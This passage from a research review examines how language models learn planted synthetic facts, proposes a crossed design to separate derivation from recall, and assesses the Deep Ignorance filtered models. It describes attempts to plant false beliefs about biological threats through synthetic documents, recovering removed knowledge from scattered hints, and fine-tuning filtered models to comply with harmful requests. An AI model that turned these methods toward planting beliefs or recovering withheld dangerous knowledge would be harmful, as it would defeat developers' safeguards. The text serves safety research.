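Gaber and colleagues measured how accuracy changes with the number of exposures. It rose roughly with the logarithm:

accuracy ≈ a + b × log(exposures)

Under this rule, going from 20 exposures to 100 adds about as much accuracy as going from 200 to 1,000. The rule can't apply at zero exposures, where accuracy is at chance, or continue forever, since accuracy can't exceed 100%.

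Their main question was whether a fact learned in one language is available in another. They divided the facts into 16 groups of 128 and trained models in two languages. Each group had 0, 20, 100 or 1,000 exposures in the first language and one of the same four numbers in the second, covering every combination. They then estimated how much each kind of exposure contributed to accuracy in language A:

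accuracy in A = α + β_A × (exposures in A) + β_B × (exposures in B)

The ratio β_B/β_A compares the effect of an exposure in the other language with that of an exposure in the language of the question. It would be 100% if training on the fact in Arabic helped with English questions as much as training on it in English. Averaged over both directions, it was 0.9% for an English–Arabic model with 360 million parameters and 5.9% for one with 7 billion. These figures are approximate, partly because the formula fits straight lines to a relationship the researchers describe as logarithmic, but they are so low that better estimates would be unlikely to change the conclusion.

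The researchers then trained models on two copies of English with separate sets of tokens, so the same word was encoded differently in each. The copies had identical grammar and meaning, but the ratio was still about zero. Models can apparently learn the same language twice without connecting the two versions.

A filter that searches only English text could miss Arabic copies of a withheld fact, but at these model sizes that leakage would do little to help the model answer in English. Carrying a fact from one language to another is also one of the simplest derivations, because the fact stays the same. Models that mostly fail at it may be poor evidence of what larger models can derive.

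Bordt and Pawelczyk approached exposure from the other direction. They chose how well the model should know a fact and let an algorithm decide how often to insert it. They took four of Chang and colleagues' fictional texts, had a small language model paraphrase each one 10,000 times, and wrote four questions per text. Every 1,000 training steps, the algorithm measured v, the average probability that the model gave to the correct answers. It compared v with a target p, which rose in a straight line from 0 at the start of training to 0.08 at the end, and then set the number of paraphrases to insert over the next 1,000 steps:

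- If v was below 0.95p, it doubled the number.
- If v was above 1.05p, it halved the number.
- Otherwise, it left the number unchanged.

This caused sudden spikes, so partway through training the researchers limited each change in the number of inserted texts to 256, and later to 64. Suppose the target halfway through is 0.04, the model is at 0.03, and the algorithm last inserted 600 texts. Doubling that number would give 1,200, but the limit of 256 allows only 856.

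The model ended at 0.05, short of the 0.08 target. Bordt and Pawelczyk count this and the 25% accuracy on questions as successful acquisition, which seems generous. If they measured accuracy on the same 16 questions, the model answered four correctly. A model that had never seen the texts would be very unlikely to answer such specific questions, so this one had clearly learned something, but it was far from knowing the texts well.

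The algorithm inserted a total of 26 million tokens, or about 6.5 million for each text. That is only 0.003% of the training data per text, but it is a large amount for a few facts about an imaginary entity. Bordt and Pawelczyk warn that the estimate is rough, because the insertion rate kept changing and the machine-written paraphrases may have been less informative than natural text.

Adjusting the exposure in this way also makes its effect harder to measure. The algorithm inserts more text when the model performs badly, so a simple plot of insertions against performance could suggest that training on a fact made the model forget it. Random counts like those of Wei and colleagues avoid this problem. The algorithm is better suited to ensuring that a model has learned certain premises by the end of training, so researchers can test what it derives from them.

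### When planting fails

Planting a fact is harder when its subject is real. In the *Deep Ignorance* project, O'Brien and colleagues also tried to plant misinformation about biological threats, the subject they had filtered out of the training data, by training models on synthetic documents that contained false claims. The models did not form coherent false beliefs, and their test scores sometimes went up.

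One possible reason is that believable misinformation contains a lot of truth. A false document about a virus still has to use the right technical terms and mention real organisms and methods. A model that had read very little about the subject could learn enough from such documents to rule out some wrong options on a multiple-choice test.

The false claims may also have been inconsistent. If two documents give different wrong temperatures for a procedure, the model has no single false value to learn. The true details the documents share would appear more consistently than any error. This would resemble Liu and colleagues' experiment with damaged texts, in which a model recovered the original from many copies that each had different errors.

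A third possibility is that models can accept a new claim without rejecting the old one. Davidson and colleagues first taught models an invented fact and then trained them on sentences that gave a different answer. The models gave the new answer to an open question, but accepted both answers when asked to judge each separately. None of the new sentences said that the old answer was wrong, so training did not directly teach the models to reject it. This probably explains less of the *Deep Ignorance* result, since a filtered model should have had little true knowledge for the misinformation to replace.

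A complete record of the planted documents was not enough to predict what the models would learn from them. Researchers who plant claims about a real subject need to test for the specific false beliefs they tried to create, because a general test of the subject can't show whether the plant failed or the model learned useful background.

### Do invented facts behave like real science?

There is some evidence that arbitrary real facts behave like invented ones. Davidson and colleagues tested commercial models on real stock prices, basketball scores and winning lottery numbers from 2002 to 2024. Nobody outside the companies knows how often these facts appeared in training, so the researchers assumed that recent events and popular subjects had more coverage. As with the invented facts, the models could recognise correct answers before they could produce them. For basketball games from around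 2013, GPT 5.4 gave the right score about 50% of the time, but accepted the right score 80% of the time and rejected a wrong one 88% of the time.

Basketball scores are real, but they have little in common with most scientific knowledge. A substance's boiling point depends on the structure of its molecules, whereas nothing explains why an invented company sells silver-plated bicycles. A model that has learned chemistry could make a good estimate of a boiling point before training on the measured value, so it may need fewer exposures to learn it. The same knowledge could make a false boiling point harder to plant. Experiments with random facts deliberately exclude help from related knowledge, so their exposure counts may not apply to science.

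Wei and colleagues have some evidence on whether related text helps. They planted passages from popular and unpopular books, and expected the models to memorise the popular ones better because the rest of the corpus was more likely to discuss them. The 1-billion-parameter models showed no noticeable difference, and the 8-billion-parameter models only a slight one. However, related text may help more with learning a scientific claim than with remembering a passage word for word. A chapter on molecular bonds can help a reader predict a boiling point, but a discussion of a novel rarely helps anyone predict its next sentence.

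Planted documents also differ from natural ones. Gaber and colleagues acknowledge that their facts are simple links between an entity and an attribute. Davidson and colleagues acknowledge that their sentences are cleaner and denser than natural text. A real scientific result usually appears alongside a method, some data and several exceptions. This surrounding material can include the premises a model would need to derive the result if it were missing.

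## How can planted facts separate derivation from recall?

Researchers can plant a set of premises in one model's training data and the conclusion they imply in another's. The first model can't recall the conclusion, and the second has no premises to derive it from. Researchers can then compare each with a model trained on neither to estimate derivation and recall separately.

### The crossed design

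Take the invented Quennet Bridge again. The conclusion is that it opened in 1846. The premises are that it opened in the same year as the Sarrow Lighthouse, and that the lighthouse opened in 1846. The training data may or may not contain the premises, and may or may not state the conclusion, so there are four arms:

| | Conclusion not stated | Conclusion stated |
|---|---|---|
| **Premises absent** | Neither | Conclusion only |
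| **Premises present** | Premises only | Both |

In the "neither" arm, the training data should still mention the bridge and the lighthouse in unrelated sentences, such as ones about their colour. Otherwise the arms would also differ in how familiar the names are.

If A is the share of questions that a model answers correctly, then

derivation = A(premises only) − A(neither)

recall = A(conclusion only) − A(neither)

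Subtracting the "neither" score removes the correct answers that come from guessing, or from hints in the names and the wording of the questions.

A third factor is how much reasoning the model may write before it answers. A model might fail to combine two facts when it has to answer immediately, but succeed if it can first write down the year the lighthouse opened. Researchers can test this without extra training by giving the finished models the same questions with different limits on written reasoning.

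The numbers in the next table are invented. Suppose each arm has 400 bridges, each with its own lighthouse, and the researchers draw every opening year at random from 20 possibilities.

| | Immediate answer | Up to 100 tokens of reasoning | Up to 1,000 tokens of reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Premises only | 8% | 41% | 62% |
| Conclusion only | 81% | 82% | 81% |
| Both | 83% | 86% | 90% |
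| **Derivation** | 3 points | 36 points | 57 points |
| **Recall** | 76 points | 77 points | 76 points |

This imaginary model recalls most years whether or not it can write anything before answering, but it derives them only when it can write first. When it can't, the 3-point difference attributed to derivation could easily be chance, because the standard error of that difference is about 1.7 points with 400 questions per arm.

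The subtraction slightly understates how often the model derives the answer, since it would have guessed some of those answers correctly anyway. If it derives a share d of the answers and guesses the rest with success rate g, then A = d + (1 − d)g, which gives

d = (A − g) / (1 − g)

With 1,000 tokens, d is 57/95, or 60%. The correction matters more for yes-or-no questions. If guessing gives 50%, a model that scores 75% is 25 points above chance, but it derived half of the answers.

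The "both" arm resembles ordinary training data, in which a fact and its premises usually appear together. Its 90% can't be divided into recalled and derived answers, because the model could have reached many of them either way. But the score can show whether the two routes overlap. If recall and derivation succeeded independently, the model would get about 92% right. A much lower score would suggest that the years it can derive are mostly years it can also recall.

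Researchers can train a separate model for each arm, or they can train one model and assign each bridge to an arm at random, as Wei and colleagues did with their copy counts. Training a single model takes less compute, but that model also trains on the bridges in the "both" arm, which are in effect worked examples of the inference. This practice can carry over to other facts. In *Learning from Synthetic Data Improves Multi-hop Reasoning* (2026), models trained by reinforcement learning on fictional puzzles got better at real questions that require combining several facts, although the puzzles and questions shared no facts. A single model's results therefore show what it can derive after practice, so researchers need separate models to test derivation without it.

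Researchers can also make the inference longer. *The Kinetics of Reasoning* (2025) describes a synthetic knowledge base of simple facts, along with composed facts that each follow from several simple ones. Its design varies how many simple facts a composed fact requires and how many composed facts appear in the training data.

### Can models use the facts they have stored?

The experiments closest to this design each lack at least one arm. In *Physics of Language Models*, Part 3.2, Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) pretrained small models from scratch on the same kind of biographies as in Part 3.1. The models could state nearly everyone's date of birth and university subject. The researchers then fine-tuned them on questions such as whether Anya Briar Forger was born in an even month, and tested them with the same kind of questions about other people. The people in the fine-tuning questions were in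 the "both" arm, and the people in the test questions were in the "premises only" arm.

The models did surprisingly poorly on these questions. After fine-tuning on data about 10,000 people, they answered the even-month question correctly 75.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. When trained to write down the month before answering, they were correct 94.2% of the time.

The gap was larger for a question with a less familiar rule. Allen-Zhu and Li gave each of 100 university subjects an arbitrary "luckiness" score and asked which of two people had studied the luckier one. After fine-tuning on 50,000 people, the models scored 53.9% when they answered immediately and 99.6% when they first wrote down the two people's subjects, against a baseline of 50.5%. Derivation therefore adds an estimated 3 points to the baseline without the written step and 49 points with it. Including written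 steps in the training examples barely helped the models when they had to answer without them.

These models could also almost never name a person when given every other detail in the biography, unless the training text had put some of those details before the name. Allen-Zhu and Li conclude that language models can't search their knowledge in reverse, because they learn to predict text from left to right.

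That conclusion may be too strong. *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (2026) trained GPT-2 small further on synthetic text about relations between entities, then tested whether it could reverse a relation. Accuracy rose from 6% with no such training to 37.5% with 30,000 examples and 98.9% with 50,000. The test supplied material in the prompt, which makes it easier than reversing a fact stored only in the model's weights. Still, the result suggests that a model can learn reversal as a general rule from enough examples.

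In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) fine-tuned four existing models: Llama 3 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o. They invented 693 sets of facts, such as "Russ is married to Hay" and "Hay was born in Showing", and asked questions such as where Russ's spouse was born. This is called a two-hop question because it takes two facts to answer.

For 450 of the sets, the training data included the two-hop question and its answer, with and without written steps, so that the models could learn how to combine facts. For the other 243, it included only the separate facts, each in 30 different wordings. The models learned those facts perfectly and answered the new two-hop questions well when they could reason in writing, but they scored no better than chance when they had to answer immediately. In that case, Llama and Qwen gave the correct answers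 about the same probability as randomly shuffled ones.

Balesni and colleagues tried to fix this. A language model processes text through a series of layers, and it has to look up Russ's spouse before it can look up the spouse's birthplace. If the model stores the birthplace in an earlier layer than the marriage, it can't use the two facts in the right order. The researchers forced Llama to store the marriage in the earlier layer, but this didn't help. If ordering had been the only obstacle, about half of the answers should have been right even without this change, since half of the fact pairs would be in the right order by luck. In a separate experiment, they rewarded the model for representing the spouse internally as it read the question. It learned to do this for the training examples but not for new ones.

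Llama did better when each pair of facts appeared in the same training document. This is weak evidence of derivation, because the model could have learned to associate Russ directly with Showing, without using the marriage. The two premises should therefore appear in separate documents. Tests of filtered models have the same problem, because a document that never states the withheld fact may still mention its two halves close together.

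The clearest success came from mixing invented and real facts. For example, Balesni and colleagues taught Llama that a fictional person's favourite programming language was Scala, then asked who created that person's favourite language. Across 17 such datasets, the model answered about 20% of the questions correctly without writing out its reasoning. It knew over 99% of the planted facts and about 65% of the real ones, so it combined the two in roughly a third of the cases where it knew both. The researchers don't know why this worked when combining two invented facts failed.

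They argue that shortcuts can't explain this result, but their random baseline may not rule out every shortcut. In one of their examples, Nadia Hassan-Virtanen was born in Finland. Virtanen is a common Finnish surname, so a model could guess the country from the name, as with the nationalities in *Hubble*. Testing the original Llama on the same questions, as a "neither" arm, would show how often such guesses are correct. Programming languages are much harder to guess from a surname, so this problem probably affects only some of the datasets.

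### Inferring a fact from scattered evidence

A two-hop question requires a model to combine only two clearly stated premises. *Connecting the Dots* (2024) tested a harder kind of derivation, inferring a fact from thousands of small pieces of evidence. The researchers wanted to know whether a model could use hints left in its training data to recover dangerous knowledge that developers had removed.

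Researchers fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on statements such as "the distance between City 50337 and Sydney is 16,900 km". City 50337 was Paris, but no document gave its name. For each of five hidden cities, the training data had about 5,000 distances and directions to places at least 2,000 km away, with some noise added. The model then had to name the city without writing out any reasoning or seeing the distances again.

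On average, the model named the right city 56% of the time. It could also use what it had inferred. When asked which food was common in the hidden city, with foods from neighbouring countries as the other options, it gave the right one a probability of 57%. It was worse at estimating distances to nearby places, probably because all the distances in training were longer.

The other four tasks tested whether this worked for more than geography:

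- **Functions:** The model trained on the inputs and outputs of 19 simple functions with meaningless names, and then had to write their definitions. It succeeded with most of the simple ones, including x + 14, and struggled with more complex ones. It was only slightly better than the baseline when it had to apply one function to the result of another.
- **Coins:** The model trained on the results of individual coin flips. It was not very accurate at stating how biased a coin was, but 22 of 24 GPT-3.5 models gave a bias of 0.8 a higher probability after training on a coin with that bias than after training on one with a bias of 0.7. Telling these two apart with 90% confidence takes at least 122 flips.
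- **Parity:** The model trained on sums of hidden ones and zeros, and learned only whether each sum was odd or even. It gave the correct hidden values a probability of 80% on average.
- **Mixture of functions:** Each training example used one of two unnamed functions. The model had to pick both from a list of five, and usually failed, though it did better than chance.

GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four of the tasks the researchers gave it. They replicated the parity results on Llama 3.

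To allow for guessing, they measured how often the model gave the right answer for the wrong name. A model that tends to answer "Paris" for any city will also answer "Paris" for City 12345. This baseline provides much of the same control as a "neither" arm, without requiring another model.

They also checked whether the model had inferred the answers during training or had recalled individual examples during the test and inferred the answers from them. They gave the original GPT-3.5 up to 200 of the examples in its prompt. It did worse than the fine-tuned model on every task, and going from 10 examples to 200 made little difference. This makes it unlikely that the fine-tuned model was reasoning from a few remembered examples, although 200 is far fewer than it had trained on.

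*Out-of-Context Abduction* (Imran, Lamb and Atkinson, 2025) tested abduction, which means inferring the best explanation for some observations. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini on descriptions of three fictional chatbots, one of which, Pangolin, always answers in German. The training data contained no examples of the chatbots talking. The researchers then showed each model a conversation in which it had apparently been answering in German, and asked it what its name was.

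This experiment had a real "neither" arm of models with no training on the descriptions. As expected, none of them identified itself as one of the chatbots. Of the trained models, only GPT-4o could do so, and only for Pangolin. It failed to recognise Albatross, which gives wrong yes-or-no answers. Examples of Axolotl, which uses words that begin with vowels, made it less likely to say "Axolotl". The trained models were better at describing the chatbots' behaviour than at naming them, but the prompt showed the behaviour, so only the name requires a fact from training.

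Other recent experiments measured broader effects. *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (2026) describes one in which a model trained to give 19th-century names for birds began to behave in general as if it were living in the 19th century. The model generalised beyond its training data, but the crossed design is hard to apply here because there is no single conclusion to state in one arm and leave out of another.

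### What the original model contributes

Most of these experiments fine-tuned a model that had already trained on a huge, unknown corpus. Since the facts are invented, that corpus can't have contained the conclusion, but researchers don't know what else it contributed. GPT-3.5 must have learned a lot about where cities are to identify Paris, and it may have trained on tables of distances from Paris or on similar puzzles. The added noise prevents an exact match with such a table, but not an approximate one.

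In *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025) looked inside a model for signs of this contribution. They repeated the city and function tasks on Gemma 3 12B and included a task in which a model learns to take risks and then has to describe itself as risky. They fine-tuned the model by training a small set of added weights, in some cases in a single layer, and left the original weights unchanged.

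The researchers found that the extra weights pushed the model's internal activations in nearly the same fixed direction regardless of the text. They then discarded the extra weights and trained a single vector to add to the activations. On most of the tasks, this worked at least as well as the fine-tuning.

They hypothesize that the original model already has an internal representation of the concept, such as Tokyo or risk-taking, and that training finds a direction that activates it. Everything the model already knows about Tokyo then becomes available for the codename. This account fits the results but is not fully established. The vector they trained was very different from the obvious candidate, which is the difference between the model's activations for the city's real name and for its codename. Retraining the vector with a different random seed also gave quite different results.

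If the hypothesis is right, the distances in *Connecting the Dots* helped the model select a city it already knew, without having to construct a new concept. This still counts as derivation, since no document identified the city. However, a model that has never read about the right answer may not be able to derive it this way. A developer who removes every description of a dangerous procedure may also remove the concept that the remaining hints would activate. Researchers could test this by removing all mention of Paris from pretraining and then fine-tuning the model on distances to it.

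The model's earlier training also affects how easily it learns the premises. Ou, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *How Do LLMs Acquire New Knowledge?*, continued the pretraining of several small models on fictional biographies. The models learned new facts about familiar entities more easily than facts about entirely new ones. Familiarity therefore makes some premises easier to learn regardless of the inference being tested, and researchers can't measure this effect without knowing what was in the original training data.

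The studies differ in how much of the training data the researchers controlled:

| Study | Training | Other knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Allen-Zhu and Li | Pretrained from scratch, then fine-tuned on questions | None beyond the synthetic text |
| *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* | Some models trained from scratch, and GPT-2 small trained further | None for the models trained from scratch |
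| Ou and colleagues | Continual pretraining of existing models | Uncontrolled |
| Balesni and colleagues | Fine-tuning of existing models | Uncontrolled |
| *Connecting the Dots* | Fine-tuning of existing models | Uncontrolled |
| Imran and colleagues | Fine-tuning of existing models | Uncontrolled |
| Wang, Engels and colleagues | Fine-tuning of an existing model | Uncontrolled |

Fine-tuning can show that a model reached a conclusion no document stated, but not which premises it used. It can also understate how well a model reasons. Balesni and colleagues' models failed to combine two facts learned through fine-tuning but succeeded when one came from pretraining, so a failure may be due to the way the model learned the facts. Training from scratch on synthetic text avoids these problems, but it produces small models that may reason poorly anyway. The best test would plant the facts for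 all four arms in a full pretraining run on ordinary text, using the insertion methods from Wei and colleagues' *Hubble*.

### What follows from the remaining facts?

The crossed design works only if the researchers know what their premises imply. The closure of a set of facts is everything that follows from it. To compute it, start with the facts, add every statement that follows from them in one step, and repeat until nothing new appears. If F is the set of facts in the training data and Cl(F) is its closure, then the arms have to satisfy these conditions:

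- In the "neither" arm, the conclusion is not in Cl(F).
- In the "premises only" arm, the conclusion is in Cl(F) but not in F, and it drops out of Cl(F) if the researchers remove any one of the premises.

The last condition rules out a second route to the answer. Suppose another document says that the Quennet Bridge opened three years after the town's railway station, and that the station opened in 1843. A model could then derive the year without using the lighthouse, and the researchers would be wrong about how it derived the answer.

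*Making LLMs Truly Forget* (Wang, Niu and colleagues, 2026) studies such routes in order to close them. The paper is about unlearning, which means removing a fact from a trained model. One example is that Ron and Ginny Weasley are siblings in the Harry Potter novels. A model that has unlearned this may still retain the fact that Arthur Weasley is the father of both, and could use it to infer that they are siblings.

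The researchers call a chain of facts like this a supporting path. To block the inference, they have to break every path, but removing every fact on every path would destroy a lot of harmless knowledge. They instead look for the set of facts with the lowest total weight that breaks every path, where a fact's weight is the model's confidence in it. This set is called a minimum cut in graph theory.

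Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model has these levels of confidence:

| | Parent of Ron | Parent of Ginny |
|---|---|---|
| Arthur | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Molly | 0.8 | 0.7 |

Two paths connect Ron to Ginny, one through each parent. Removing the facts that Arthur and Molly are Ginny's parents breaks both paths with the lowest total weight, 0.6 + 0.7 = 1.3. The model could still name Ron's parents.

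Wang, Niu and colleagues tested this on Qwen3.5-27B and Gemma4-31B, using the 100 facts with the most supporting paths in each model. They scored each method by how far it reduced the model's confidence along those paths, from 0 for no reduction to 1 for complete removal. With one unlearning method on Gemma, removing only the target facts scored 0.387. Removing all the supporting facts found in their search scored 0.999, but the model then gave its original answers to only 20% of questions about related facts. Removing the minimum cut scored 0.583, and the model gave its original answers to 84% of those questions.

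Researchers face the same trade-off when they choose how broadly to filter pretraining data, except that the minimum cut is meant to find the least destructive filter. It could also help researchers design a "neither" arm that keeps as much of the surrounding knowledge as possible.

However, the score measures only whether the model still retains the premises, not whether it can combine them. A model with both premises might still fail, as Balesni and colleagues' models did when they had to answer immediately. A more direct test would be to ask the model whether Ron and Ginny are siblings and let it reason before answering.

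The study also shows how hard it is to find every path. The search on Gemma found 1,376 valid paths, while a search of a knowledge graph built from the novels found 2,794. The second search covered a single fictional world with a known text, so finding every path to a fact in real science would be far harder. It would also be less clear what counts as following from the premises, since many scientific conclusions are only probable.

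Planted facts make the problem easier because the researchers write them all, but a second route to an answer can still appear by accident. In Allen-Zhu and Li's biographies, a person's employer fully determines the city where they work, so a model could recall the city from the biography or derive it from the employer. *How do language models learn facts?* (2025) adapts this type of biography so that no fact follows from any other. The crossed design needs the same precaution for every fact outside the planned premises.

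Researchers can detect some accidental routes to the answer by adding arms that plant only one of the premises. A model given only the premise that the bridge and the lighthouse opened in the same year should do no better than chance. If it does better, there is probably another route to the answer or a hint in the question's wording.

### Using the arms to label reasoning traces

Several research groups are trying to build detectors that can tell from a model's written reasoning or internal activations whether it derived an answer or recalled it. To test a detector, they need examples where they already know which it did, and the arms of a controlled run can provide them. When the "premises only" and "conclusion only" models both answer a question correctly, a good detector should label the first model's reasoning as derivation, because that model never saw the conclusion stated, and the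 second's as recall, because it never saw the premises.

The "conclusion only" model might also recall that the bridge opened in 1846 and then invent a plausible argument for that year, as in the post-hoc reasoning described earlier. Researchers would know that the answer did not come from the argument, so they could test whether a detector wrongly classifies the answer as derived.

Lucky guesses make some of these labels wrong. In the invented example, the "premises only" model derived 60% of the answers with 1,000 tokens of reasoning and guessed the rest with a 5% success rate. About 3% of its correct answers would be guesses, which is tolerable. With no reasoning, about 60% would be guesses, and the labels would be nearly useless.

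Allen-Zhu and Li used similar arithmetic to check their results. When their model wrote the birth month before answering the even-month question, it got the month right 91.0% of the time. If it guessed on the rest, it should have answered the question correctly about 95.5% of the time (91.0% + 9.0% × 50%). It answered correctly 94.2% of the time, so most of its correct answers depended on recalling the month.

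Another way to remove lucky guesses is to check the model's written reasoning. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) generates arithmetic problems from a graph of which quantities depend on which. It counts an answer as correct only if the final number is right and the written steps match the graph. For the bridge, researchers could keep only the answers whose reasoning mentions the lighthouse and its opening year. But this discards any derivation the model carries out without writing it down, which may be the kind that a detector is most needed for.

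Labels are hardest to get for the "both" arm, where the model could have used either route. One solution is to make the two routes give different answers. If the premises imply 1846 but the training data also states that the bridge opened in 1851, the model's answer indicates which route it used. *Reason to Rote* (2025) did something similar with addition problems and two-hop questions such as "Who is the crush of the mentor of Adam?" The researchers gave some training questions wrong answers, which a model can reproduce only by memorising them. They then compared the model's internal computations on these questions with those on new questions that it had to work out. Such a conflict may change the model's behaviour, though, so the results might not apply to ordinary data, where the premises and conclusion agree.

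Existing detectors mostly rely on weaker labels. *RADAR* (2025) trained a classifier on 30 prompts, which it labelled as recall or reasoning by question type. It labelled "2 + 2 equals" as recall, but a test question about the sum of 10 and 15 as reasoning. These labels may be sensible guesses about most models, but they aren't evidence of how a particular model gets the answer.

Labels based on question type can also reward a detector for using an irrelevant feature. *Beyond Fixed Directions* (2026) compared questions from a mathematics benchmark with trivia questions and found that token count alone could separate the two with about 96.5% accuracy. The researchers then built a better-matched dataset, but acknowledge that its labels describe the type of task, not how the model learned the answer. Controlled arms solve most of this problem because the questions are identical. The written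 reasoning may still be longer when a model has to derive the answer, so a detector should have to beat a simple rule based on length.

No study seems to have scored a detector of written reasoning against matched arms like these, although one could easily have been overlooked. *Reason to Rote* has labels that come fairly close, but it used them to study how memorisation works inside the model. *Diagnosing Memorization in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning, One Token at a Time* (2025) looks for memorisation in individual tokens of the reasoning. A method of that kind would be a good candidate for the test, because researchers would know which steps state a planted premise and which ones the model had to produce itself.

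## What have open filtered models shown?

Most researchers can't afford to pretrain a model for every arm of an experiment, but they can download models that others have trained with and without text on a particular subject. The main example is the *Deep Ignorance* suite, which researchers at EleutherAI (a non-profit research group), the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford released in 2025. O'Brien and colleagues wanted to know whether a model trained on very little text about biological threats would continue to lack that knowledge after its release, when anyone can train it further. Outsiders might also use the models to test derivation, though the team didn't design them for that.

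### The models

Each model has 6.9 billion parameters and was trained on 550 billion tokens. The first 500 billion came from English web pages, and the last 50 billion made up the annealing stage. Half of the annealing text was more web pages, and most of the rest was scientific papers, Wikipedia and question-and-answer examples. The researchers included more science than usual so that the unfiltered model would know enough about the subject for filtering to make a visible difference.

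Their filter starts with a list of 6,178 technical terms, which a language model extracted from about 15,000 papers on the subject. It flags any document that contains two or more of these terms. About 91% of documents pass this check, which takes almost no compute because it only matches strings. A small classifier can then select which flagged documents to delete.

The strong filter deletes every suspect document without using the classifier. It removed 8.42% of the pretraining documents and 9.36% of the annealing documents. The weak filter is identical in pretraining but uses the classifier in annealing, where it removed 4.96% of the documents. The name "weak" is a little misleading, since 91% of that model's training used the strong filter.

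On a labelled test set, the keyword list caught 98% of the target documents, but more than half of those it flagged were harmless. Most of the labelled documents were scientific papers or rewritten versions of them, and the researchers didn't measure how well the filter worked on the actual corpus. They set the classifier to delete a document if any part of it had more than about a 1% chance of being on the subject. A random sample of its deletions includes a news report on oil prices during the pandemic, an encyclopedia page about a cancelled basketball tournament and a programmer's question about protecting code from reverse engineering.

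### A test that models could guess

The researchers tested the models on the biology part of WMDP, which has 1,273 four-option questions. Always choosing the longest option scores 46%, compared with 25% for random guessing. The unfiltered model scored 52.8%, so this result alone is weak evidence that it knew the subject.

O'Brien and colleagues looked for guessable questions by giving three other language models only the answer options. The models still chose correctly 50–55% of the time, and all three were right on 405 questions, compared with about 20 expected from independent random guessing. Removing those 405 left 868 questions that are harder to guess.

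The researchers also made a version of the test without answer options. The model is given only the question, and they calculate the probability it assigns to each of the four answers, adjusting for length. The model is correct if it assigns the highest probability to the right answer. They dropped 197 questions that don't work in this format, such as those with "both A and D" as an option.

| Questions | Unfiltered | Strong filter | Weak filter |
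|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,273 | 52.8% | 39.9% | 41.2% |
| 405 guessable | 73.3% | 49.1% | 56.8% |
| 868 harder to guess | 43.2% | 34.7% | 33.9% |
| 1,076 without options | 36.3% | 24.4% | 26.8% |

Filtering lowered accuracy on the guessable questions by 24 and 17 points, but by only about 9 points on the others. Answering the guessable questions therefore probably takes some knowledge of biology as well as tricks like choosing the longest option. If the tricks were enough, removing biology from the training data should have made little difference.

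One of the guessable questions asks why mice that have had one type of flu are partly protected against another. A student with some immunology could work out that the protection must come from something the two viruses share, and only the correct option mentions proteins that stay the same across viruses. Removing such questions makes sense for measuring what a model has memorized, but a researcher studying derivation would want to keep them, because a model can answer them from general principles.

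### What remained after filtering

On the questions that are harder to guess, the filtered models scored about 9 points above chance, half the unfiltered model's margin of 18. Without answer options, they did no better than chance, given a standard error of about 1.3 points. O'Brien and colleagues summarize the filtered models as close to random chance. That is fair for the test without options, but it overstates the effect of filtering on the multiple-choice test, where even the lower of the two scores is about six standard errors above chance.

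One explanation is that the filtered models learned enough to compare the options but not enough to favour the right answer when the options aren't shown. Another experiment supports this. The researchers tuned small changes to the models' internal activations to produce correct answers on 32 separate questions. These changes were surprisingly effective on the multiple-choice test, but not on the test without options. Tuning on 32 questions can't teach a model the answers to hundreds of others, so the changes probably improved how the models chose between options, as the researchers also suspect.

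The test without options may also be too hard to show whether a filtered model can derive a few of the answers. The unfiltered model scored only 11 points above chance on it. Llama 3.1 8B, a similar-sized model with much more training, scored 64.6% on the harder multiple-choice questions and 46.3% without options.

A filtered model could also do badly because it has had less practice with multiple-choice questions. To check this, O'Brien and colleagues trained the unfiltered and weak-filter models on about 99,000 multiple-choice examples screened with the keyword list. Both models improved by about 2 points, so the gap between them stayed about the same.

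The filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered one on general tests. Averaged over four benchmarks, the unfiltered model scored 56.1%, the strong-filter model 55.5% and the weak-filter model 57.9%. The weak-filter model's apparent advantage comes almost entirely from LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, where it scored 54.1% and the unfiltered model scored 47.1%. But the paper also reports 51.9% on LAMBADA for what appears to be the same unfiltered model, so a difference of a few points means little. The researchers claim only that filtering caused no apparent loss in abilities outside biology. That is less reassuring for a test of whether a model can derive a withheld fact, since many of the premises would come from biology.

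Filtering may work less well against unwanted behaviour than against unwanted knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues also tested two 1.7-billion-parameter models that Maini and colleagues had trained in 2025, one on unfiltered data and one on data without toxic or harmful text. The filtered model was only slightly harder than the unfiltered one to fine-tune to comply with harmful requests, and it was more vulnerable to prompts that included examples of compliance.

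The researchers suggest that a model can learn to comply with requests from almost any text in which someone does what they are asked, because complying takes no precise information. A scientific fact appears in only a few documents, and a model can't derive an arbitrary fact from other text. This explanation is plausible, but the evidence is thin because the two pairs of models differ in size, training and how the researchers tested them.

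### Giving the model the answer

O'Brien and colleagues also had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write 1,000 multiple-choice questions based on the abstracts of biology papers. Each question was supposed to be hard for a non-expert but trivial for one who had the abstract. The models answered every question both with its abstract (open-book) and without it (closed-book).

The filtered models scored close to chance without the abstracts but did nearly as well as the unfiltered model when given them. O'Brien and colleagues note that the small remaining gap may exist because the unfiltered model can combine the abstract with what it learned in training.

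This shows that the filtered models can understand text about the subject and use it to answer questions. It doesn't show that they can derive anything, because the abstract contains the answer. A more useful test would supply the premises without the conclusion. For the Quennet Bridge, the prompt would contain the two premises about the lighthouse. A model that succeeds with the premises in the prompt but fails without them probably can't access them from its own training. If a model fails even with the premises in the prompt, its failure without them is not evidence that the conclusion couldn't be derived from its training data. Outsiders could run this test on the released models without training anything, ideally on a harmless subject.

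The open-book test also distinguishes filtering from circuit breaking, a method applied after pretraining that trains a model to scramble its internal activations when it encounters an unwanted subject. On closed-book tests, circuit-broken models did about as badly as filtered ones. But they also did poorly when the prompt contained the answer, so a lack of information alone doesn't explain their failure. A low closed-book score can therefore mean either that the model lacks the knowledge or that it can't use it.

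### Relearning as a measure of absence

Further training can help show whether knowledge is missing or only suppressed. A model that still has the knowledge should recover it faster than a model that never had it can learn it. The test measures how much further training a model needs to match the unfiltered one.

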